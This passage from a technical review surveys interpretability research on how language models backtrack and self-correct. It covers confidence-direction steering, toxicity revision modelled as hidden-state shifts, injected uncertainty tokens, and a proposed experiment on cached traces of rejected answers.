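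Cheng and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence triggers backtracking. After each proposed answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model generated. They then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low numbers from the average for high ones. Adding this direction after a proposed answer made the model less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction based on whether the model went on or stopped had a similar effect on backtracking but barely changed the stated confidence.

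When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction from the middle of the reasoning onward, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the backtracking that disappeared therefore can't have been fixing errors, as one would expect from models that usually return to the answer they already had.

### Moral self-correction

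In some tests of self-correction, the user asks the model to make its text less offensive. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts*, propose that such a request simply shifts the hidden state away from toxic words. Suppose that the shift in round t has strength λ_t, and that each unit of strength lowers the logits of toxic words by d relative to all others. If the odds of a toxic word start at r, then after k rounds they are

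odds = r · exp(−d (λ_1 + … + λ_k))

In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model continued 500 sentences and then revised each continuation four times. The average toxicity score fell from 0.138 to 0.078 after the first revision, but only to 0.069 by the fourth. If the formula describes what happened, the later shifts must have been much weaker than the first.

The hidden states support the theory better when the request is to make the text *more* toxic. Lee and colleagues added up the dot products of the first shift with the vocabulary vectors of the 100 most toxic words, and did the same for the 100 least toxic. The totals were 106 and −10 with a toxic instruction, but −9.5 and −8.8 with a non-toxic one, so the non-toxic shift hardly distinguished the two groups. In any case, such a shift would act on a whole class of words at once. It would work equally well on a toxic sentence someone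 else had written, and doesn't require any record of the milder words the model passed over the first time.

### Inserted doubt

A model could also prompt its own revisions by stating its confidence after every step. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to do this on mathematics problems they solved only some of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each solution. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95 and 99.9 percent. Among steps at the same point in a solution, stated confidence separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

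The models did respond when Theron changed the number. Theron cut each solution off after the first error, wrote in a confidence of either 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. The same test on correct steps showed what false alarms would cost. The middle columns give the percentage of right final answers:

| Model | After an error, 95% | After an error, 10% | After a correct step, 95% | After a correct step, 10% | Break-even |
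|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 45% |

The last column is the share of warnings that must be right before inserting doubt does more good than harm:

break-even = loss on correct steps / (gain on errors + loss on correct steps)

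For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56 percent of the warnings have to be right for the gains to offset the losses. The sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the step number filled in, worked better than the 10 percent figure in all four models, but none of them fixed more than 43 percent of the errors with it.

Theron concludes that the models can revise but fail to monitor themselves, which holds for the numbers they write. Their hidden states may contain more information about their errors, as the confidence signal after an answer suggests. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the first step of a model's reasoning to predict whether the solution would be right, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text. Yet the models rated their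 confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the hidden-state signal to repair the errors it revealed.

### The missing experiment

All these interventions affect whether a model tries again. "Wait" and a 10 percent tag are the same for every question, and the directions are averages over many problems, so none of them supplies the answer to a particular question. When a correction succeeds, the right answer must therefore come from the text, the model's weights or something the model stored earlier. None of these studies tests whether a stored trace of a specific rejected candidate contributes.

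Suppose that a model writes "The Colosseum is in Paris", having ranked "Rome" second, and usually corrects itself a sentence later. A test of the trace could go like this:

1. Record the keys and values that the model cached at "in", just before "Paris".
2. Replace the part that represents "Rome" with an equally strong trace of another city, such as "Milan", and leave every word of the text unchanged.
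3. In a second set of runs, make an equally large change in an unrelated direction.
4. Let the model continue from each version, and count how often it corrects "Paris" to "Rome", to "Milan" or not at all.

If the model uses the trace, corrections to "Rome" should become rarer than in the runs with the unrelated change, and some corrections to "Milan" might appear. If it recomputes the answer, it should still write "Rome" as often as before. The replacement must not disturb what the model stored about the Colosseum, because that would also interfere with recomputing it. One could check this by asking the model in the same run where the Colosseum is and seeing whether it still answers as reliably.

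Researchers would also need enough cases in which they can name the rejected candidate. They can easily create these by planting errors, but planted errors may leave unusually strong traces. Models that reason in their hidden states before writing anything are another source. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in 32 percent of multiple-choice questions, one option led for at least three steps before another took over and became the answer. In 72 percent of these reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent by chance. These reversals aren't self-correction, but researchers could use them to identify an abandoned candidate and alter its trace before the model writes its answer and has a chance to revise it.

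A clear effect on corrections to "Rome" would be strong evidence that the model uses the trace to correct itself. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model might recompute the answer only when the trace is missing, much as backup heads take over after an ablation.
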